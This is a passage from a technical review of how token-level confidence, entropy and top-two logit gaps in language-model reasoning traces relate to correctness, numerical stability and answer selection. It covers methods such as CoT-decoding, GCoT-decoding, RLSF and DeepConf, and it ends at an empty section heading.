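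Even a sudden loss of confidence can occur in a trace that reaches a correct answer. In *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) scored each position by adding its token entropy to a measure of how much the token probabilities had changed since the previous position. Wrong traces generally had higher peak scores than correct ones, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.74 on 300 GSM8K problems, depending on the model and sampling temperature. Entropy accounted for nearly all of this separation. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with greedy decoding, the highest entropy alone reached 0.650, compared with 0.657 for the combined score and 0.511 for the change in probabilities alone.

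At the peak, however, the top-two logit gap fell by an average of 1.82 in correct traces and only 1.05 in incorrect ones. In correct traces, the top token was typically about 8 times as likely as the runner-up, but only 1.3 times as likely at the peak. In incorrect traces, the ratio fell from about 4.5 to 1.6. A sharp drop can therefore precede a successful change of course, but the evidence is limited to 900 traces from one small model, only about 100 of which were correct.

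Accuracy was also higher when the peak came early. In a separate set of 100 traces, accuracy was 46% for peaks in the first quarter of the trace and 14% for peaks in the second half, but only 14 traces peaked that late. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early disruption leaves the model time to recover.

### Correcting a few decision tokens

If a weak model makes its bad choices at uncertain positions, better choices at only those positions should improve its answers. Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, tested this with Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small model without reasoning training, and Qwen3-8B, a much stronger reasoning model. Whenever the two models' token probabilities differed sharply, the larger model wrote one token, and the small model wrote the rest of the trace.

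The table gives average results on six mathematics tests, with eight traces per question. The last column shows the share of questions for which at least one of the eight was correct.

| Who wrote the tokens | Accuracy | At least one correct in eight |
|---|---|---|
| Small base model alone | 13.0% | 36.0% |
| Larger model wrote 4%, where the models disagreed | 29.1% | 61.4% |
| Larger model wrote 13%, where the models disagreed | 52.4% | 80.0% |
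| Larger model wrote 25%, at random positions | 26.4% | 55.2% |
| Larger model wrote the first 25% | 25.7% | 58.4% |
| Larger model wrote 8%, where the small model's entropy was high | 65.8% | 87.2% |
| Larger model alone | 78.1% | 87.3% |

Choosing the right tokens to replace mattered more than replacing many of them. The small model's entropy was enough to find these tokens, without comparing the models. High-entropy positions contained unusually many words such as "first", "but", "suppose" and "check". Among tokens that Shen and colleagues could classify as planning or calculation, planning words made up 1.9% overall but 15.8% of the 1% with the highest entropy.

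Low confidence at these positions appears to mark a choice between continuations and, often, the model's lack of knowledge about which to take. But the replacement tokens came from a stronger model, so the experiment does not show what would have happened if the small model had used its own second-choice token. Some of the improvement may also come from a change of style. In one example, the base model alone got stuck repeating a wrong solution, while with assistance it produced "Hmm" and "Wait" and checked its answer several times. A few such words might lead a base model to imitate a reasoning model's habit of checking, even if they correct no particular mistake.

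### What this means for deleting text

The explanations fit different kinds of positions. Low confidence at the first word of a response mostly reflects a choice between workable approaches, at least for instruction-tuned models. At planning words in a weak model's trace, it more often marks a choice that the model gets wrong. Very low confidence in the middle of a calculation is best treated as a risk of error. When "So" and "Thus" have similar probabilities, the difference may be only in wording, but none of these experiments swaps such words and checks whether the reasoning stays the same.

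The meaning of low confidence matters for compression because some methods delete confident text and others delete unconfident text. The argument for deleting confident text is that a model could easily work out a predictable step again, but later steps may need what that step supplies. For example, the line "462 = 3 × 147 + 21" is routine arithmetic, but it is also the first line to give the answer, 21.

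Deleting low-confidence text could remove mistakes and unproductive steps. It could also remove the sentence where the model chose its method, such as dividing rather than factoring, and leave a calculation with no stated plan. Whether a step counts as low-confidence also depends on how it is scored. A recheck might open with an uncertain "Wait" and continue with twenty highly predictable tokens of arithmetic. It would count as low-confidence if only the opening were scored, but as confident if the score were averaged over the whole step.

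## The top-two gap and the stability of a trace

Whatever its cause, a small top-two gap means the model is close to writing a different token. The gap is therefore a natural measure of a trace's stability, meaning how much of the text stays the same when the model's calculations change slightly. Under greedy decoding, the link between gap and stability is exact at a single position, looser for the whole trace, and looser still for the answer.

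### When a disturbance changes the chosen token

Suppose greedy decoding would choose token *a*, with logit z_a, over a rival *b*, with logit z_b. A disturbance adds d_a to the first logit and d_b to the second. The rival overtakes the leader if z_b + d_b > z_a + d_a, which rearranges to:

d_b − d_a > z_a − z_b

The right-hand side is the original logit gap between the leader and the rival, which for the runner-up is the top-two gap. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, except in exact ties, the chosen token changes if and only if at least one rival meets this condition.

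In the earlier example, "So" has a logit of 2 and "Wait" has a logit of 1. Raising both by 0.7 leaves the gap at 1, so greedy decoding still writes "So". Lowering "So" by 0.6 and raising "Wait" by 0.5 changes the logits to 1.4 and 1.5, so greedy decoding writes "Wait". If no logit moves by more than some amount ε, a gap above 2ε guarantees that the token stays the same. The token may also stay the same with a smaller gap, because the disturbance might move both logits together or push them further apart.

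Changing one token can change all the text after it, because it alters the later logits and the gaps between them. The new text may never return to the original wording, although both versions may reach the same answer. In one of Du and colleagues' tests, with a limit of 256 tokens, 24 of 59 pairs of diverging outputs differed in length, by as much as 236 tokens.

All this applies to greedy decoding. With sampling, the random draw can change a token even when the logits are identical.

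### How rounding disturbs the logits

In ordinary use, the main disturbance is rounding. Computers store each number with a limited number of binary digits. Language models often run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only 7 digits after the leading 1. FP16, also 16-bit, keeps 10, and the 32-bit format FP32 keeps 23.

BF16 keeps so few digits that the order of addition can change the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the sum of 1, 0.0016 and 0.0027. Just above 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 to that rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds down to 1 again.

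The order in which a graphics processor (GPU) adds numbers depends partly on the batch size, the number of requests it handles at once. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source of differences between runs of a language model. Other people's requests can therefore change the text a user gets for the same prompt.

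Yuan and colleagues give an example in which two greedy runs on the same question chose different words. The table shows each token's probability at the position where the runs split, and its logit relative to that of "have", calculated from the probability ratios at a temperature of 1.

| Token | Probability, run 1 | Probability, run 2 | Relative logit, run 1 | Relative logit, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
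| know | 49.75% | 46.64% | 0.125 | 0.000 |
| have | 43.91% | 46.65% | 0 | 0 |
| need | 3.18% | 3.39% | −2.625 | −2.622 |
| 'm | 2.47% | 2.63% | −2.878 | −2.876 |
| 've | 0.49% | 0.52% | −4.496 | −4.497 |

In the first run, "know" was *e*^0.125 (about 1.13) times as likely as "have". In the second, the two were almost exactly tied, and "have" was chosen. The logits of the other tokens barely moved relative to that of "have", so the difference between the runs came from a drop of 0.125 in the logit of "know".

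That number probably comes from BF16 rounding. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 16/128, or 0.125, apart, so a single rounding step for one token could explain the change. All the relative logits in the table are also within 0.005 of a multiple of 0.125. This is an inference, because Yuan and colleagues list probabilities for this example, not logits.

Small gaps between the top two logits are common. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), which studies a technique where a model checks several drafted tokens at once, reports a gap of 0.25 or less at 5.6% of positions on GSM8K. Checking four tokens at a time instead of one changed 60% of 150 greedy outputs within 128 tokens.

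Most near-ties still keep the same top token under any given disturbance. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small Qwen2.5 model in FP16 on the same texts, first one at a time and then in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, all with a gap below 0.05, but these were only 4.4% of the positions with gaps that small.

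### Variation across hardware and number formats

Yuan and colleagues measured how much these changes affect results. They tested four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, covering two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy on AIME 2024 was 9.15 percentage points in BF16, or slightly less than three of the test's 30 questions, and zero in FP32. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't have reasoning training, it was 1.71 points in BF16.

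Trace length also varied, with a standard deviation in BF16 of about 9,190 tokens for the reasoning model and 211 for the other model, although the reasoning model also had a much higher length limit. Yuan and colleagues calculated the standard deviation for each question and then averaged, so the mean length over the whole test probably varied much less.

This is a problem for research on compression, which often compares trace lengths before and after a change. If the two lengths come from single greedy runs on different hardware, rounding could account for part of any difference. Yuan and colleagues recommend using FP32 for single greedy runs, or else sampling many traces and reporting error bars. With 64 traces sampled per question in BF16, the same reasoning model's accuracy on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of only 0.37 points across six set-ups.

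Du and colleagues changed only the number format, from BF16 to FP16, on the same hardware. Between 49% and 100% of greedy outputs diverged, depending on the model and test. The 100% cases came from Qwen-family models whose FP16 calculations sometimes failed completely, a more serious problem than near-ties.

For TinyLlama-1.1B, a small chat model, 59 of 100 outputs on GSM8K diverged. The median gap between the top two logits at the point of divergence was about 0.00001, and 30 of the 59 gaps were exact ties. At comparison positions in the outputs that stayed the same, the median gap was 5.9. In a related measurement, rounding error moved the top two logits relative to each other by about the same amount in both groups, on average 0.039 where outputs diverged and 0.036 where they agreed, so the size of the gap determined whether the error changed the output.

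This suggests a fix that takes little compute. Du and colleagues recalculated the logits in FP32 from the model's final internal state whenever the gap fell below 0.001, which happened at about 1% of positions. On an A10G GPU, the share of identical outputs rose from 41% to 63% for TinyLlama and from 31% to 67% for Llama-3.2-3B, while the other four models gained between 0 and 10 points. The benefit also depended on the hardware, since Qwen2.5-3B gained 3 points on the A10G but 20 on an L4. For TinyLlama, recalculating at every position worked slightly worse than recalculating only at near-ties, because it altered logits at positions that had been safe.

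Getting identical text every time requires more checking. *MarginGate* (2026) applies the same idea to differences caused by batch size, with a wider threshold. It restored identical outputs on Llama-3.1-8B by rechecking 18.56% of steps.

Du and colleagues did not find that longer outputs diverged more often, though they had expected this because longer outputs have more positions where a token could change. MATH-500 outputs were roughly three times as long as GSM8K outputs, yet 44% of TinyLlama's outputs on MATH-500 were identical in both formats, compared with 41% on GSM8K. For Llama-3.2-3B, 30% were identical on MATH-500 and 31% on GSM8K. The MATH-500 test had only 50 problems and its outputs averaged at most about 600 tokens, so these results are weak evidence about reasoning traces of 10,000 tokens.

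### Deliberate disturbances

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, tested changes whose size and direction they controlled, unlike rounding errors, which are tiny and have no chosen direction. They had five agents, all running on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with greedy decoding, discuss health-insurance policy for 20 rounds. After checking that they could replay the discussion exactly, they altered the model's internal state at one chosen token and looked for any change in the next ten tokens.

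Low-gap positions branched in 604 of 5,120 tests, each at a single position, and high-gap positions branched in none of 2,560. One eighth of the tests were controls with no disturbance. Without the controls, low-gap positions branched in 604 of 4,480 tests, or 13.5%.

More than half of the branches came from the strongest disturbance, which was as large as the internal state itself. For disturbances up to a tenth of that size, there were 142 branches in 3,200 rows, or 4.4%. The rows also came from only five points in one discussion, so they are not thousands of independent tests. However, the contrast was similar in a further set of scenarios, with 542 branches in 3,640 low-gap rows and 3 in 1,820 high-gap rows.

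The direction of a disturbance matters, as the flip condition implies. When Shimao and Khern-am-nuai pushed the internal state in the direction that most reduced the gap, the text branched 43.3% of the time, compared with 2.5% when they pushed equally hard in the opposite direction. The probability that a token will change therefore depends on what kind of disturbance is likely as well as on the gap.

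They then continued the discussion from 15 of the branches. The text remained different in all 15, but the committee's final decision changed in only 3. The gap helps locate where the wording can split, but it does not show whether the split will change the decision.

### Training a model to widen the gap

If near-ties make text unstable, training could make them rarer. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty added a penalty to the usual training loss:

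loss = usual loss + λ × max(0, m − (z₁ − z₂))

Here z₁ and z₂ are the top two logits, m is the target gap, and λ sets the strength of the penalty, which is zero once the gap reaches m. They set m to twice the 99.9th percentile of the changes in the gap that they had measured from batching. They doubled the percentile because the top logit might fall while the second rises. A change in the gap already includes both movements, so the doubling serves as a safety margin, but in their tests it also gave the best trade-off between reducing near-ties and preserving prediction quality.

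The table compares two versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, both fine-tuned on GSM8K. The first three rows compare each model's output for a question run alone with its output for the same question in a batch of 32.

| Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with the gap penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that changed | 197 | 128 |
| Outputs that diverged | 53.8% | 38.1% |
| Median gap where tokens changed | 0.125 | 0.125 |
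| Accuracy on GSM8K | 35.9% | 33.1% |

The penalty made changes rarer but left the remaining ones just as easy to trigger, because training does not affect the size of the rounding errors. A system that rechecks near-ties would still need about the same threshold to guarantee identical text. The benefit also did not carry over from mathematics to programming problems, and the training experiments used only very small models.

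The drop in accuracy is a reason not to treat wide gaps as a goal in themselves. The penalty favours whichever token the model already ranks first, even when that token is wrong, so a model can become more confident and more repeatable while giving fewer correct answers.

### Stable wording and stable answers

Two traces can differ in most of their words and still reach the same answer. Du and colleagues compared BF16 and FP16 outputs on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems graded by running the code.

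| Model and test | Identical text | Same result, right or wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B, HumanEval | 32% | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, HumanEval | 26.2% | 97.6% | 50.0–52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, GSM8K | 18–25%, depending on the prompt | 81% | 27–28% |

TinyLlama's perfect agreement means very little, because it solved only one of the 164 problems, and two failed programs count as the same result. The Qwen2.5-3B result on HumanEval is more informative because the model solved about half the problems. Nearly three quarters of its programs differed between formats, but only 4 of the 164 results changed.

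On GSM8K, the same model was much less stable. Switching between BF16 and FP16 changed whether the answer was right on 19 of 100 questions. Nine were right only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so overall accuracy moved by just one point. Average accuracy can therefore hide many changes to individual answers. The model may have been unstable partly because it did poorly with this prompt. Llama-3.2-3B got 66% of the questions right when prompted in the format it was trained on, and only 2% of its results changed.

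Reasoning models can often reach the right answer even after someone changes their reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes three ways a model can respond to an altered step. Suppose a problem adds 3 apples to 5, and someone edits the model's working to add 7 instead, for a total of 12. The model might continue with the original total of 8, notice the error and correct it, or carry 12 forward, which is the only response likely to change the answer.

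von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested this kind of recovery in nine open reasoning models. They took correct traces for problems in mathematics, science and logic, cut each one at five different points, and made one of seven changes. These included adding a wrong step, inserting a false fact, replacing a step with unrelated Wikipedia text, and paraphrasing everything so far. The model that wrote the trace then continued it eight times, and the researchers counted a recovery if at least five continuations gave the right answer.

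Most models recovered nearly every time, and larger ones generally did better. In a separate test on logic problems, up to five wrong steps were inserted, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them, and accuracy was measured over all continuations. QwQ-32B got 99.8% right after one wrong step and 99.1% after five. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the smallest model, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 45.6%. Models may recover less often on harder questions, since the tests used only problems that all nine models had already solved.

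Recovery also took extra tokens. A wrong step made the rest of the trace 9% to 32% longer in eight of the nine models, and the Wikipedia text made it at least 53% longer in all nine. An answer can therefore stay the same even when the trace gets longer.

Paraphrasing, by contrast, shortened the traces of seven models, often by around 60%, and lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, including the false statements. An automated judge found 92% to 98% of a sample of paraphrases equivalent in meaning to the originals. But the paraphrases removed expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same style. About 7.6% of the sentences that followed expressed doubt, compared with 15.3% in undisturbed traces. This is a reason to be careful when compressing traces by rewriting them, since a summary can keep every fact and still change how the model continues.

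Adding "Wait" right after a disturbance helped models recover on the logic problems. Averaged across models, recovery rose by 7 to 21 points when the disturbance was the opening of an unrelated line of thought, and by about 3 points or less for other disturbances. The researchers inserted the word themselves, so this is more direct evidence of its effect, at least after a disturbance, than its association with wrong answers.

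### Stable but wrong

A model can give the same output every time and nearly always be wrong. When Du and colleagues ran TinyLlama entirely in FP32, it produced identical text in every repeat on 100 GSM8K questions but answered only two correctly. Serving software that removes the effects of batch size has the same limitation, because it makes wrong answers repeatable too.

Stability can also mean that different continuations lead to the same answer, even if their wording varies. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) measures this by cutting a trace at some point, sampling N continuations, and calculating the share that reach the original trace's final answer:

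stability = (number of continuations with the same final answer) / N

Suppose a trace for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 contains the earlier slip, 157 instead of 147, and ends in 1. If nine of ten continuations from just after the slip also end in 1, the stability is 0.9, although the right answer is 21. The study found that correct answers were not always more stable than incorrect ones, and that models can settle on a wrong answer very early.

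*SABER* (2026) offers some evidence in the other direction. At each step of traces for olympiad problems, it compares the model's answer to a neutral prompt with its answer to a prompt implying that it needs to correct itself. In correct traces, the two answers agreed increasingly often as the reasoning went on. The findings can both be true if correct traces usually become stable but some wrong ones do too. An answer that keeps changing would then be a reason for doubt, but stability wouldn't rule out an early mistake that the model never revisited.

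## Confidence in the final answer as evidence about the reasoning

At many positions in a trace, the top two tokens have similar probabilities only because the same point could be worded in different ways, which reveals little about the answer. One solution is to measure the gap between the top two probabilities only on the tokens of the final answer, and to treat a wide gap as a sign that sound reasoning came before it. The idea comes from a 2024 method for models that often answered without reasoning. It works less well on models that reason every time.

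### CoT-decoding

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, worked mainly with pre-trained models, which had learned to continue text but had little or no training in following instructions. Given a question and the prompt "A:", such a model usually wrote an answer straight away under greedy decoding, and the answer was often wrong. A less likely first token sometimes led to a worked solution instead. Their method, CoT-decoding, looks for these solutions in four steps:

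1. Take the ten most likely first tokens.
2. Continue from each one with greedy decoding, which gives ten paths.
3. Find the answer in each path. For arithmetic, this can be the last number.
4. Score each path by the average top-two gap over the answer's tokens, and return the answer with the highest score.

For an answer of n tokens, the score is:

answer-span gap = (1/n) Σ (p₁ − p₂)

If the answer is "60" and its two tokens have gaps of 0.05 and 0.07, the answer-span gap is their average, 0.06. A variant adds up the scores of all paths that reach the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

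In one published example, Kylar wants 16 glasses at $5 each, but every second glass costs 60% of that price. Eight glasses at $5 and eight at $3 come to $64. The table shows five paths from PaLM-2 Large, a Google model from 2023.

| Rank of first token | What the path contained | Answer-span gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | $60, no working | 0.029 |
| 2 | $60, no working | 0.058 |
| 3 | $60, no working | 0.058 |
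| 8 | $60, no working | 0.032 |
| 10 | Working, then $64 | 0.994 |

A majority vote over these paths would return $60, while CoT-decoding returns $64.

A low score indicates a guess, which may still be right. When the same model was asked whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year, two paths that first gave the year as 1964 scored 0.949 and 0.978. A path that said only that the year was even scored 0.0, although that answer is correct.

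Wang and Zhou compared several ways of choosing among the ten paths, using the first 100 GSM8K questions and 100 questions about celebrities' birth years:

| How PaLM-2 Large's answer was chosen | GSM8K | Birth years |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy path | 44% | 57% |
| Highest log-probability | 37% | 55% |
| Highest length-normalised log-probability | 51% | 57% |
| Highest answer-span gap | 72% | 95% |

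The top-token probability did slightly worse than the gap. Wang and Zhou advised against using entropy, which they considered inaccurate because vocabularies are large and software often truncates them.

On the GSM8K questions, the score was better at identifying reasoning than correct reasoning. Of the 100 top-scoring paths, 88 contained reasoning but only 72 reached the right answer, so at least 16 contained reasoning and still ended in a wrong answer.

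These results are from models of that period, and CoT-decoding helped less after instruction tuning, which had already made worked solutions more likely. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 9.9% to 25.1% for the pre-trained Mistral-7B, but only from 31.2% to 38.2% for the instruction-tuned version.

### Answers in free text

CoT-decoding needs an answer that a program can find and match. That is easy for "64" but harder when one path says that three people "all served as presidents" and another says that each of them occupied the White House. Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GCoT-Decoding*, adapted the method to such questions. After each path ends, their program adds "So the answer is:" and the model writes a short answer. The score combines the gap over that short answer with the length of the reasoning:

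score = [log(1 + r) / log(1 + r_max)] × answer-span gap

Here r is the number of reasoning tokens in the path and r_max is the number in the longest path. If the longest path has 200 tokens, a path with 50 keeps 74% of its gap. This scaling favours worked solutions over bare guesses, but also favours padding.

A second, small model then turns each answer into a vector, and the program groups answers whose vectors are close. It adds up the scores in each group and returns the first answer from the group with the highest total. GCoT-decoding also starts from more widely spaced first tokens, ranked 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, because the few most likely ones often lead to the same mistake. If a token's probability falls below 0.2, the program can go back to just before the first such token and try others.

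The table gives accuracy for GSM8K and, for SQuAD and BARQA, the share of responses that contain the reference answer. SQuAD tests reading comprehension, and BARQA tests whether a model can work out what a word such as "they" refers to.

| Model and test | Greedy | CoT-decoding | GCoT-decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, GSM8K | 11.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.9% | 36.3% | 41.7% |
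| Gemma-7B, SQuAD | 42.8% | 25.7% | 54.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SQuAD | 60.6% | 40.9% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, BARQA | 44.4% | 32.0% | 38.9% |

GCoT-decoding beat CoT-decoding in all nine combinations of model and free-text test, and beat greedy decoding in eight. On tests with fixed answers, it lost to CoT-decoding in five of nine combinations.

Much of the gain came from pooling the paths. When Luo and colleagues used only the highest-scoring path instead, Gemma-7B's result fell from 21.8% to 15.3% on GSM8K and from 54.6% to 41.9% on SQuAD, slightly below greedy decoding. Agreement between paths therefore mattered at least as much as confidence in any single path.

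### The copying problem

A model can be confident in text that follows from an earlier mistake, as in the divisor example with the wrong remainder. The final answer is an extreme case, because the trace has usually stated the result already and the model only has to repeat it.

Suppose two traces for Kylar's question both find that eight glasses cost $40. At "8 × 3 =", the model gives "24" a probability of 0.50 and "26" a probability of 0.40. Sampling picks "24" in one trace and "26" in the other, and the rest of the arithmetic is sound. With each number treated as one token, the gaps might look like this:

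| Position | Correct trace | Trace with the slip |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 3 = | 24 (gap 0.10) | 26 (gap 0.10) |
| Total | 64 (gap 0.97) | 66 (gap 0.97) |
| So the answer is | 64 (gap 0.99) | 66 (gap 0.99) |

Both traces have an answer-span gap of 0.99. The only sign of doubt is at the multiplication, which the score ignores.

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested this explanation on models that answer questions about images. They took traces in which Qwen3-VL-8B had mentioned its eventual answer, replaced every mention with a mask, and recalculated the probability of the same answer. They used the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one, to measure how well that probability ranked right answers above wrong ones.

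| What the model saw before the answer | Prediction rejection ratio |
|---|---|
| Question only | 0.498 |
| Question and full trace | 0.141 |
| Trace with random tokens masked | 0.210 |
| Trace with mentions of the answer masked | 0.475 |

On OK-VQA, a set of questions that require general knowledge about a picture, masking the answer restored most of the lost signal, while masking the same number of random tokens restored little. This is strong evidence for copying. The evidence is less clear on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems. Masking the answer also helped, but masking random tokens did substantial harm, probably because it removed parts of the calculation.

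The problem was worse in a version of the model trained to reason. It answered 80.3% of MathVista questions correctly, compared with 63.6% for the ordinary version answering directly, but the ratio for the answer's probability fell from 0.432 to 0.011. Agreement among ten sampled answers became a better guide, and its ratio rose from 0.345 to 0.767. Unlike rereading one trace, sampling again gives the model a chance to avoid the slip.

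Images may make copying more damaging, because a trace can settle on one reading of an unclear picture. Text models show a milder effect. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, compared direct answers with step-by-step ones on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reasoning raised accuracy from 80.8% to 91.6% and lowered the AUROC of the answer token's probability from 0.80 to 0.76. For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, accuracy rose from 54.6% to 77.4% and the AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.64. Besides copying, some of the fall may occur because the remaining mistakes are harder to detect by any measure, as they would be if reasoning mostly corrects the ones that were easiest to spot.

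A model's confidence in its answer still carries some information after reasoning. In *PiCSAR*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) split Llama-3.1-8B's responses on MATH-500 at the median log-probability of the trace and at the median log-probability of the answer given the trace.

| | Low answer confidence | High answer confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low trace confidence | 31.6% correct | 39.0% correct |
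| High trace confidence | 62.2% correct | 71.7% correct |

Accuracy was 7 to 10 points higher when answer confidence was high, and 31 to 33 points higher when trace confidence was high. Even the smaller difference may be inflated, because responses that never reached an answer automatically received a very low answer score. The trace score isn't adjusted for length, so short traces tend to score higher, and these may come from easier questions.

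Calibration follows the same pattern. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tested five models on three sets of mathematical word problems. For every model on every set, averaging token probabilities over the whole response gave a lower calibration error than averaging over the answer, although some differences were within the margin of error.

### When every trace contains reasoning

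Copying also explains why the answer-span gap worked so well in 2024. A model that answers Kylar's question directly has to produce the total in one step, and its probabilities are spread over several candidates, while a model that has written out the working only has to repeat the last line. The gap therefore separated guesses from worked answers, which were right more often. Once every path contains working, nearly every path gets a high score, and the gap distinguishes much less between them.

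Wang and Zhou's own results show the change. The table gives PaLM-2 Large's accuracy on the full GSM8K test set, with and without a prompt to reason step by step.

| Method | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy path | 34.8% | 75.1% |
| Majority vote over ten sampled paths | 40.6% | 85.3% |
| Path with the highest answer-span gap, out of ten | 63.2% | 78.6% |
| Answer with the highest total gap, over ten paths | 64.1% | 87.0% |

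Without the prompt, the most confident path was right far more often than the majority vote, but with the prompt it scored 6.7 points lower. For Mistral-7B with the prompt, the two were about level, at 40.2% for the most confident path and 39.4% for the vote.

Adding up the gaps still gave the best result for both models, so the gap might be useful for weighting votes even when it is a poor way to pick one path. But greater variety among the paths could account for some of the advantage, because the weighted vote used paths with ten different first tokens, while the plain vote used randomly sampled paths.

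Current reasoning models are closer to the right-hand column, since they write a trace by default. The timing of the measurement also matters, because a model can copy its trial answer from the trace only after the trace contains a result.

### Using the gap as a training reward

CoT-decoding generates ten paths for every question. van Niekerk and colleagues moved that computation into training with reinforcement learning from self-feedback (RLSF). For each training question, they generated ten paths with CoT-decoding and ranked them by answer-span gap. They then paired the paths and treated the more confident one in each pair as better, without using correct answers or human ratings.

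They trained on these pairs in two ways. In the first, they trained a separate reward model to predict which path in a pair ranked higher, then used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the language model to earn high rewards. In the second, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model on the pairs without a reward model. Each cell below gives accuracy, followed by expected calibration error. ARC Easy tests elementary science and CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, both with multiple-choice questions.

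| Model and test | Before training | CoT-decoding | RLSF with PPO | RLSF with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (R1-distilled), GSM8K | 53.7%, 0.43 | 58.5%, 0.41 | 58.6%, 0.42 | 50.7%, 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 85.6%, 0.12 | 89.2%, 0.11 | 88.1%, 0.13 | 84.7%, 0.17 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ARC Easy | 97.0%, 0.16 | 96.3%, 0.03 | 97.0%, 0.05 | 97.1%, 0.19 |
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.5%, 0.25 | 58.9%, 0.23 | 61.1%, 0.20 | 59.8%, 0.31 |

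With PPO, the trained models came close to CoT-decoding's accuracy while writing only one path per question. With a further arithmetic test included, PPO raised accuracy in five of six pairings and lowered the calibration error in four. DPO made calibration worse in five of the six. PPO's large improvements in calibration were on multiple-choice questions. On GSM8K, the Qwen model remained badly calibrated, its error falling only from 0.43 to 0.42.

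That model's starting accuracy is also surprisingly low. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen et al., 2025) reports 90.6% on GSM8K for the ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. The two versions were trained differently, but a difference this large suggests that unfinished traces or badly formatted answers may have lowered the first model's score. If so, some of the gain from RLSF could have come from fixing those faults.

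Prabhudesai and colleagues used a related reward, the negative of the token entropy averaged over the whole response. Training with it raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 11.0% to 27.0%, compared with 15.6% for a reward that only checked the answer's format. The model trained on the same 30 questions it was tested on, but without seeing the answers. Entropy over the closing part of the response tracked accuracy well, while entropy over the final answer alone tracked it poorly. This is consistent with the copying problem, since the closing part can include the last calculations as well as the repeated result.

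Both groups warn that rewarding confidence can backfire when a model is confidently wrong, and van Niekerk and colleagues note that RLSF may reinforce such errors. The risk is probably greater for models that always reason. If all ten paths for a question end by restating their result, small differences in how predictable the last line is will determine which path the training rewards, so the path that ends in $66 could rank above the one that ends in $64.

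## Scoring and discarding whole traces by confidence

DeepConf, a method by Fu and colleagues, scores the reasoning in a trace rather than the final answer, because the answer's tokens provide little information once the trace has stated the result. It generates many traces for a question, discards those with low confidence and takes a vote among the rest. It raised accuracy on several hard mathematics tests, but a later audit on a small model found that its main score mostly measured trace length.

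### How DeepConf scores and votes

DeepConf reduces a trace's top-k confidence values to a single score, using one of the rules described earlier. The score is the confidence of the lowest-confidence 2,048-token window, the mean of the lowest tenth of windows, or the confidence of the last 2,048 tokens. DeepConf compares these scores with a plain mean over the whole trace.

In the offline version, the model finishes every trace before the filtering begins:

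1. Generate 512 traces for the question and score each one.
2. Keep the highest-scoring 10% (about 51 traces) or 90% (about 461).
3. Give each remaining trace a vote equal to its score.
4. Return the answer with the highest total.

If C_t is the score of trace t, the total for an answer *a* is:

V(a) = Σ C_t, over the kept traces that end in *a*

Weighting votes by confidence changes very little on its own, because the scores lie close together. Suppose 300 traces with an average score of 16 end in one answer, and 212 traces with an average score of 18 end in another. The first answer wins by 4,800 to 3,816, and the second would need an average score above 22.6 to win. Across 23 pairings of a model with a test, weighting by the lowest-window score without any filtering gave an average accuracy of 83.0%, the same as a plain majority vote. Keeping only the top tenth of traces raised it to 84.4%,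 so nearly all the benefit came from the filter.

Accuracy also depended on which part of the trace was scored. Filtering on confidence in the first tenth of each trace lowered average accuracy to 81.9%. Fu and colleagues suggest that this early text is mostly restatement and planning, which looks much the same whether or not the answer is right.

### Halting traces before they finish

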